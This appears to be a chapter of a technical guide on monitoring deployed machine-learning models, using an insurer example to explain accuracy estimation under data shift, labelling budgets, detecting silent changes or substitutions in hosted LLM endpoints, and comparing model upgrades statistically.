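*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) later supported ATC but showed that its accuracy depends on the choice of confidence score. On heart images with artificial changes, ATC had an average error of 3.2 points when it used the model's highest class probability and 18.8 points when it used energy, another common score. The paper's own method, MOVAL, combines several scores and had an error of 3.3 points, no better than ATC with the highest class probability on this test.

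Some newer methods check only whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses the model's confidence to look for such a fall. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a monitor based on disagreement between models that aims to ignore harmless shifts. The paper proves that D3M rarely raises false alarms and reliably detects harmful shifts, but only under certain assumptions. It also reports that D3M's detection rate varied more from run to run, so the monitor needs careful tuning.

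Other methods use evidence from outside the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on that model become unreliable when a shift in the data biases its predictions, so it adds a large general-purpose model. This second model may make the same mistakes. The evaluator in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) adapts to a small set of labelled cases before it estimates accuracy on unlabelled ones, which seems more promising because labels can reveal the model's errors.

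Most methods of this kind assume that the same input still has the same right answer, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The paper addresses a different complication, where the population changes while faults appear in the data. The insurer would face this if a storm hit in the same week that its upload form broke.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the insurer checks the 81% estimate by having staff label 200 random letters from June, and finds that the language model got 140 right. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. If the model's accuracy were 81%, the chance of 140 or fewer right answers would be less than 1 in 1,000.

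The relation between inputs and answers has probably changed, but the insurer should first rule out two other explanations. The supplier may have replaced the model, in which case the new one would probably answer some of the stored March letters differently. Or the June letters may include unfamiliar ones on which the model is overconfident, and the staff who read the errors would notice that.

Suppose neither is the case, but 24 of the 60 errors are about groundwater in cellars. In May, the insurer rewrote its policies so that groundwater counts as "flood" instead of "water". The customers' letters haven't changed, and the model still enters "water" with high confidence. Under the old rule, those 24 answers would be right, and the accuracy would be 164 out of 200, or 82%. So the estimate of 81% was close to the model's accuracy under the old rule, which the insurer no longer used.

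The agreement method would be wrong in the same way. If all the models still classify groundwater as "water", they agree as often and the line fits as well as before. The matching 81% estimates are therefore only weak evidence that either method is right. Staff found the problem only because they labelled by the current rule rather than March's instructions.

### Why no method can detect every change

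The argument from the groundwater example applies generally. If two insurers receive identical letters and use identical models, but only one has changed its rule, any method that looks only at the letters and the models' outputs must give both the same accuracy estimate. With true accuracies of 82% and 70%, that estimate is wrong by at least 6 points for one of them.

Garg and colleagues prove a more general result. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old cases and answers and of the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without a further assumption that fixes how those inputs relate to their answers. Every method for estimating that accuracy relies on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

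They also show that two standard assumptions can give different results for the same data. In this invented example, 20% of a group of claims are fraudulent. Receipts are missing from 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, so they are missing from 24% of all claims. A simple classifier that flags every claim without receipts is right 88% of the time. Then the share of claims without receipts rises to 45%.

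| Assumption | Fraud rate now | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| A claim without receipts is as likely to be fraudulent as before, and so is a claim with them (covariate shift) | 33% | 82% |
| Fraudsters and honest customers lose receipts as often as before, but there are more fraudsters (label shift) | 50% | 85% |

The inputs alone can't tell the insurer which row is right. It might know from other evidence, for example if its website stopped accepting attachments for a week. (In that case neither row would apply, because honest customers would be missing receipts more often.)

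The methods are still useful despite the proof, because many harmful changes do affect the inputs or the model's confidence, and a daily check that takes little effort can find those early. But accuracy can fall without triggering an alarm, so the insurer needs some fresh labels even when nothing looks wrong.

### Spending a small labelling budget

Suppose the insurer can label 300 of June's 10,000 letters. It could label the same random sample of 200 as before, to measure accuracy, and 100 letters that look doubtful, to find faults. A letter counts as doubtful if the model's confidence is low or a second model gives a different answer. This applies to 2,000 of the 10,000 letters, including 40 of the 200 in the random sample.

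| | Doubtful letters | Other letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Random sample: right ÷ labelled | 20 ÷ 40 | 120 ÷ 160 | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |
| Targeted sample: right ÷ labelled | 50 ÷ 100 | none | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Both samples added together | 70 ÷ 140 | 120 ÷ 160 | 190 ÷ 300 = 63% |

The 63% is too low because doubtful letters make up 47% of the labelled letters but only 20% of all letters. The insurer can correct this by weighting each group by its true share:

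accuracy = 0.20 × (70 ÷ 140) + 0.80 × (120 ÷ 160) = 70%

The general rule is to weight each label by 1 ÷ the letter's chance of selection. The insurer labelled 7% of the doubtful letters and 2% of the others, so each doubtful label stands for about 14 letters and each of the others for 50. This works only if every letter had a known chance of selection above zero, so the insurer has to draw the 100 targeted letters at random from the doubtful ones. If an employee picks the 100 strangest instead, weighting can't correct for that choice, and the insurer should leave those letters out of the accuracy figure.

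The targeted labels add little to the accuracy estimate. The margin of error is about ±6.4 points with the random sample alone and ±5.6 points with the weighted combination. It would have been about ±5.2 points if the insurer had labelled 300 random letters instead. The reason to label doubtful letters is to find errors for staff to study. Half of these letters are wrong, so labelling 100 of them gives staff about 50 errors, compared with about 30 from 100 random letters.

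But the targeted sample would probably have missed the groundwater problem, since the model was confident about those letters. The insurer should set the size of the random part first, based on how precise an accuracy figure it needs, and not cut it when the monitors raise no alerts. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, so about 800 random letters would reduce it to roughly 3 percentage points.

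Fraud is too rare for a small random sample to show the fraud classifier's catch rate. The insurer can instead sample flagged and unflagged claims separately and weight the results, as in its local test. It also has to start investigating the sampled unflagged claims straight away, because those answers take just as long to arrive and ordinary business will never produce most of them.

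## Detecting changes in a model hosted by someone else

When staff found that the language model was right on 70% of June's letters instead of the estimated 81%, the insurer had to check whether the supplier had replaced the model. It couldn't use a file hash because it didn't have the file, and pinning fixes only the name under which the supplier serves the model. The insurer therefore had to look for evidence in the model's replies.

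An endpoint is an address at which one company serves one hosted model. A deployer can check whether the model has changed since last month by comparing today's replies with replies it stored then. To check whether the model is the one the company says it is, the deployer also needs replies from a copy it trusts, such as published weights that it has downloaded and run itself.

Testing whether a hosted model has changed over time doesn't show whether it is the model the host claims to serve. A host that has served a cheaper substitute since the first day will pass every monthly comparison. A company that openly fixes a bug in its own model may fail one. If the model's maker doesn't publish the weights, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against, so they can usually tell only whether the model has changed.

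### The ChatGPT drift study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so everyone accepted that the models had changed, but people disagreed about whether GPT-4 had lost ability.

In the first version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed,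 but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and in the revised paper accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always answers "prime" would score 50% on this set, so the March version must have correctly identified some of the non-primes. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the non-primes in the range Chen and colleagues used are even and so easy to recognise.

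The June version also mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638. That instruction had raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

The results for code show more clearly how a change of format can look like lost ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share was still 52% for March but 70% for June.

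A change of format can still cause serious problems. If the insurer's software is built to read "water" and the model starts to write "Damage type: water", the field on the form may stay blank for every such letter. The insurer could fix that with a line of code, whereas a model that can no longer distinguish water damage from fire damage needs replacing.

The study also measured ordinary variation between runs. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers changed between runs.

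### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test that needs only text. It works like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the real task.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference, with the same settings.
3. Take every two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
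4. Use these counts as the similarity in the formula for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), described earlier.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times to find out how often chance gives an MMD at least as large.

If each word is one token, "the pipe burst upstairs" and "the pipe leaked upstairs" match in three of four positions. The count is crude, because one extra word at the start of a reply would shift all the others out of position. But it gave the most powerful test of those the researchers tried, including one that compares every shared string of text.

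The test can compare a hosted model's replies with last month's, to check whether the model has changed, or with those of a trusted copy, to check whether the two models match. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power was 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, two changes that hosts might make without telling customers. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, from 32 to 16 bits per weight.

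The test can detect a change even when the prompts are unrelated to it. The researchers trained a small Llama model on computer code for a single pass through 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. The insurer could therefore hope to detect many of the supplier's changes with its usual letters, even changes made for very different customers.

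In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each advertised as serving one of four Llama models from Meta. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both versions. They repeated each test ten times at a 1% false-alarm rate and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats found a difference. Eleven of the 31 failed, including every one served by Perplexity. The most expensive single test cost $0.93.

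Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. However, the sample replies suggest that Perplexity's version mainly gave less varied answers, and a host running the right weights can cause that by ignoring the temperature a customer requests. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the host has substituted another model.

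One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that nobody shared the results with any of the hosts before publication. The audit is also more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how these companies serve models now.

### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to look for changes in a model, and its method needs only one token of reply.

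The numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed anything. A server processes several requests at once, and the other requests can slightly alter the result, as can the machine that handles the request. The insurer therefore can't treat every difference as a change, and has to compare averages:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, ask for one token, and store the log probabilities that come back (usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens). Do the same on the later date.
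2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability over the ten replies from each date.
4. Calculate the statistic S, the average difference between the two dates, ignoring the sign:

S = (sum over all tokens of |average before − average after|) ÷ number of tokens

In this invented example, the lists contain three tokens:

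| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −2.30 | −2.34 | 0.04 |
| S (average difference) | | | 0.12 |

To find out whether 0.12 is unusual, the insurer runs a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the 20 replies as in the two-sample test described earlier and recalculating S each time. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show whether the supplier changed the weights, the hidden instructions that come before each prompt, or the machines that run the model.

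### Cost and sensitivity

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some further for between 1 and 512 steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then tested the altered and original models using log-probability tracking, model equality testing, and a comparison of scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. AUROC here is the chance that a test's statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one.

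| | Log probabilities | Model equality testing | Algebra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all changes | 0.915 | 0.670 | 0.878 |
| Smallest share of weights removed that the test detects well | 1/1,024 or less | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Cost of sending each prompt once an hour for a year | $0.14 | $146 | $332 |

"Detects well" means an AUROC of at least 0.9. On this measure, log-probability tracking was at least 64 times as sensitive as the algebra questions and 512 times as sensitive as model equality testing. Its lead over the algebra questions in the first row is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

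All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights unchanged, because it alters a model much less per step than ordinary training. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. A full test takes ten rounds before the change and ten after it, so an insurer that sends one round an hour would need about ten hours to collect a complete new batch.

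### The 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten companies, for more than four months in total. They didn't use the permutation test to decide which endpoints had changed, because at a 5% false-alarm rate, an hourly test would give about 438 false alarms a year on each unchanged endpoint.

They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next set. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. Under this rule, they would not report the change in the example above.

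The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven companies, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Two of these changes also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, so there were slightly fewer than 37 separate events. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No company confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 detected changes was probably harmless. The tokens' spelling changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change in how the host converts tokens to text. The count could be too low, because the strict rule would miss most small changes.

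Many deployers can't use the method because their host doesn't return log probabilities. Of the 710 working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, only 23% returned them. A host can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum reply length. During the study, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

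### Using prompts that are nearly tied

If the endpoint returns only text, the insurer can look for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. They work because a low temperature exaggerates small differences between tokens. With two candidate tokens, the chance that the model picks the first is

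1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

where the gap is the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. In an exact tie the gap is 0, and the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small update moves the gap to 0.01:

| Temperature | Share of replies with the first token, before and after | Replies needed on each date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50.25% | More than 600,000 |
| 0.01 | 50% and 73% | About 70 |

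The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the first token had been ahead by 1 instead of 0, the model would pick it almost every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update, and the insurer would learn nothing. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a prompt with one best token becomes useless for detecting small changes, while one whose top tokens are tied becomes increasingly sensitive to almost any change.

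To find such prompts, the insurer sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints the researchers tried. They report that the method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method and performs about as well as methods that use log probabilities. It may not work on endpoints where near-ties are hard to find. Like log-probability tracking, it checks only the first token, so both could miss a change by the supplier that shortens long replies without altering how they begin.

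### Replies that don't fit the claimed model

A dishonest host could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest hosts also serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add their own system prompts, often without telling customers.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish an honest setting from the part-time use of a substitute model. Its premise is that an honest setting shifts all the replies a little, while a part-time substitute produces a few replies that look wrong for the claimed model. The method uses only text from the endpoint, but the auditor has to run its own copy of the claimed model, so the method works only with open-weight models.

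1. Send 200 different prompts and collect one reply to each.
2. Use the copy to calculate how surprising each reply is. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. The reply's score is

   z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

For example, if the copy's own replies would have an average total of 60 with a standard deviation of 6, a reply with a total of 81 scores 3.5.
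3. Choose the single temperature for the copy that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that a legitimate setting causes.
4. Count the replies that still score above 3.
5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, finds the count that at most 5% of batches exceed under each setting, and uses the highest of these counts. In the tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

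The researchers measured false alarms on 26 endpoints they considered plain and honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below their limit of 10%. At that rate, a monthly audit would wrongly flag an honest endpoint about once every 14 months.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the list of legitimate settings. When the list omitted word penalties, the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. The 26 also exclude hosts with more unusual settings. One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though the researchers had no evidence that it used the wrong model.

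For power, they mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the claimed one. These are some of the results when the substitute wrote 10% of the 200 replies:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
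| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The median power was 99% across all 16 combinations of substitute and reply length. But it was only 7% for long replies from the previous Qwen release served by its developer, even with a quarter of the replies replaced and 400 requests. The same release was much easier to detect when another host served it, so the method may partly be detecting the host's settings rather than the substitute model.

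Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Under the same conditions, the researchers' adapted versions of two earlier tests, including model equality testing, had no power against 10% substitution. The researchers all work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the earlier tests themselves, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. They also constructed every substitution in the power tests, so the results don't show that any commercial host mixes models like this.

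### Moonshot's vendor verifier

A model's maker can also test the companies that host it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many hosts sell access to them. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users often reported odd benchmark scores, and that misused settings caused a significant portion of these. It responded by enforcing certain settings, including a fixed temperature, on its own service. It then noticed subtler problems, including a large difference in scores on one benchmark between its own service and another host. After testing various hosts, it concluded that such differences were widespread.

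Its Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks:

- whether the host enforces the required settings
- reading text in pictures, as a quick test
- answering questions about varied images
- competition mathematics, whose long answers expose faults that short tests miss
- calling tools
- programming tasks, which Moonshot has not released for others to run

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

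The tool check has two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. The F1 score measures whether the hosted model calls a tool when it should, with results from Moonshot's own service as the reference:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted tool calls that the host made. Moonshot's service is the standard for which calls are warranted, so a host whose model used tools more sensibly than Moonshot's would lose points.

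vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives detailed figures for one comparison. An engineer ran a Kimi model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and put it through an earlier version of the verifier with about 4,000 requests:

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Tool calls with the right format | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
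| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

(The article's text gives 971 instead of 1,007 for the repaired version.) Schema accuracy was higher before the repairs, when the model made less than a fifth as many tool calls as Moonshot's service. A host that reported only schema accuracy could therefore make a badly broken service look fairly good. The F1 score after the repairs was 83.6%.

The faults were in the software around the model. vLLM left out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply, and it converted empty messages into a form that the model's prompt template couldn't handle. It also rejected some tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the official format. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these with an extra program, so its perfect score doesn't come from the model alone.

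Moonshot has an interest in the results because it competes with the hosts it tests. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the verifier as a way to choose between hosts and also promotes Moonshot's own service as much better at calling tools. But Moonshot also knows better than anyone how the model should behave. Most of the checks are public, so an insurer choosing between hosts for a Kimi model could run them and add some of its own letters as test cases.

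### Faults that ordinary evaluations missed

A model's maker may not notice for weeks that its own service has got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. The company says that all three were in the infrastructure and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first fault, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third could make the software drop the most likely next token, but only under certain conditions, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

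Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It says its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

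A simple calculation shows how an average can hide the first fault. Suppose a model reads 90% of letters correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones:

| Share of requests sent to the wrong servers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 0.8% | 89.8% |
| 16% | 86.8% |

The insurer's test of 200 letters has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it would be unlikely to detect either fall. Log-probability tracking could also miss the misrouting. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, an hourly prompt would reach one about once every five days, and one unusual reply hardly changes an average of 24 replies.

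The faults also didn't affect all users equally. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. The insurer's test prompts could therefore all reach healthy servers while many of its real letters didn't. The insurer should send test letters through the same account and software as real ones, at different times of day. It can also check every reply for obvious errors, such as unexpected Thai characters. Anthropic added a test for such characters after the incident and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

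In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the products built around the model, chiefly its programming tool, Claude Code:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default for how long the model reasons | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Forgetful and repetitive replies |
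| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep replies short | Worse code |

Anthropic says the API that other companies use to reach the model was unaffected. A test of that API would have found nothing, even though Claude Code users had good reason to think the model had changed.

Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The company had tested the instruction about short replies for several weeks without finding a decline. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after the company removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that starts a new session each time would not trigger it.

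Both accounts come from the company whose service failed, and outsiders can't check most of the details. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* offers some independent support for the second account. It describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and slower to research it first. InfoQ says these symptoms closely match the three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims.

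The insurer has its own software around the language model, including a prompt, the address lookup and the code that fills in the form. If the forms get worse but the endpoint test shows no change, the insurer should check this software next. It can send a few stored prompts straight to the endpoint and compare the replies with its full system's output.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the endpoint returns and whether the insurer has a trusted copy of the model.

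| Access | Method and question | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities from the endpoint | Log-probability tracking: has it changed? | About $0.14 a year for hourly prompts | Faults that affect few requests; changes after the first token |
| Text only | Border inputs: has it changed? | About 1/30 of the next best text-only method, after up to about 1,500 requests to set up | Endpoints with few near-ties; changes after the first token |
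| Text, plus stored replies or the published weights | Model equality testing: has it changed, or is it the named model? | Less than $1 per test | Small changes; can mistake honest settings for another model |
| Text, plus the published weights | API-TAIL: is it the named model, all of the time? | Less than $0.16 and a few minutes of computing per audit | Some close relatives of the model; can flag hosts that add instructions |
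| Text and tool calls, plus the maker's results | Vendor verifier: does it perform like the maker's service? | About 15 hours on two large servers for a full run | Tasks outside the checks; faults that the maker's service shares |

The insurer could use either of the first two methods hourly or daily on its current language model, whose weights it can't download. It could add model equality testing once a month, with its stored replies as the reference.

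A model's replies can change without a matching change in its accuracy. When Gao and colleagues compared the coding results of different versions of the Llama models, the distance between two versions' replies explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart because they gave different wrong answers. The first four methods in the table can't show whether a change made the model better or worse. When one of them signals a change, the insurer should run its labelled letters through the endpoint again and compare the accuracy with the stored baseline before deciding what to do.

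## Deciding on upgrades, alarms and rollbacks

When a component changes, the deployer can accept the new version, go back to the old one, or limit what the system does while investigating. If the supplier announces the change, the deployer can compare the two versions before switching. If the first sign is an alarm, the deployer has to find out whether anything is wrong and, if so, which component caused it.

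### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the supplier of the language model offers a new version and keeps the old one running for a while. The insurer runs both on the same 1,000 labelled letters:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 62 | 38 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 92.2%, because the new version fixes 62 letters and breaks 40. Each broken letter is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is defined in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the negative flips by all cases, which gives 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4%. The two rates can differ a lot when the old version was often wrong, so the insurer should ask which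 one a supplier is quoting.

McNemar's test checks whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 898 letters on which the versions were both right or both wrong. If neither version is better, each of the other 102 letters is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = 22² ÷ 102 = 4.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 4.7 or more about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the gain is probably real. If the insurer had treated the results as two separate samples of 1,000 letters, the same 2.2-point gain would have given p ≈ 0.08. Pairing helps because both versions process the same easy and hard letters.

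The test only concerns the net gain, though. The insurer still has to look at what broke:

| Claim type | Letters | Fixed | Broken | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 600 | 45 | 10 | 89% | 95% |
| Theft | 300 | 15 | 6 | 92% | 95% |
| Storm | 100 | 2 | 24 | 90% | 68% |

More than half of the broken letters are about storms, and chance would almost never produce a split of 24 to 2. In the week after a storm, half of all letters might be storm claims. The new version would then get about 81% right and the old one 90%, so the insurer should block this upgrade. Alternatively, it could use the new version for water and theft and keep the old one for storms, as long as the supplier still offers both.

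An upgrade can do net harm even when its errors are spread evenly. With 62 fixes and 40 breaks, the insurer loses if an average new error costs more than 1.55 times what an average fix saves. This is plausible because staff may already know the old version's mistakes and check for them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) similarly notes that, in software, any new error can disrupt later processing steps even if average performance improves.

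### How often new language models break old answers

Sheng and Lu counted negative flips in five updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before | Of those, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
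| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 points | 559 | 132 (24%) |

Some of the answers lost on MMLU-Pro were probably lucky guesses, so the losses are less alarming than they look. Most questions have ten options. If Qwen2.5 knew 35% of the answers and guessed the rest, about one in six of its correct answers would be luck, and a new guess would usually be wrong. That could explain roughly half of its 365 losses. The same update broke only 3% on GSM8K, where lucky guesses are much less likely because the model has to produce a number.

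*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. The newer data fit that pattern loosely on MMLU-Pro but not on GSM8K, where Mistral gained 12.7 points but got almost a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The paired comparison is therefore worth running even when the overall gain is large.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each question ten times to separate real changes from random variation. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 2.8 points. Counting a difference of two correct answers in ten as a real change, Cacioli found that Qwen3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. That criterion is fairly lenient, since a question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show that much difference about half the time by chance. But the typical change was nine answers in ten,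 which is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen3 got worse at law but better at economics, physics and psychology. In a second pair of models, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics.

He also used the Llama pair to check how well a single run of each version finds the changed questions. This comparison marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that did change reliably. The single runs used a temperature of zero and the repeated runs didn't, which may explain some of the mismatch.

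The insurer can deal with this by running each letter five times on each version and calling it broken only if the number of correct runs falls from at least four to at most one. A letter that both versions get right half the time would be called broken by chance about 3.5% of the time. The insurer should also compare two sets of runs of the old version, because any letters called broken in that comparison are noise.

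Sheng and Lu tried to keep the gains and avoid some of the losses by sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this caught 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the same kind of risk signal brought no net gain. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results. Splitting the work by claim type, as in the storm example, seems safer because the insurer can test the split in advance.

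All of these models are small, and their flip rates may not hold for the larger hosted model that the insurer uses.

### Alarms from repeated tests

An hourly test at the 1% level gives about 88 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated long enough, will raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

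The simplest of three common remedies is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each of the 8,760 hourly tests has to use a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0006%.

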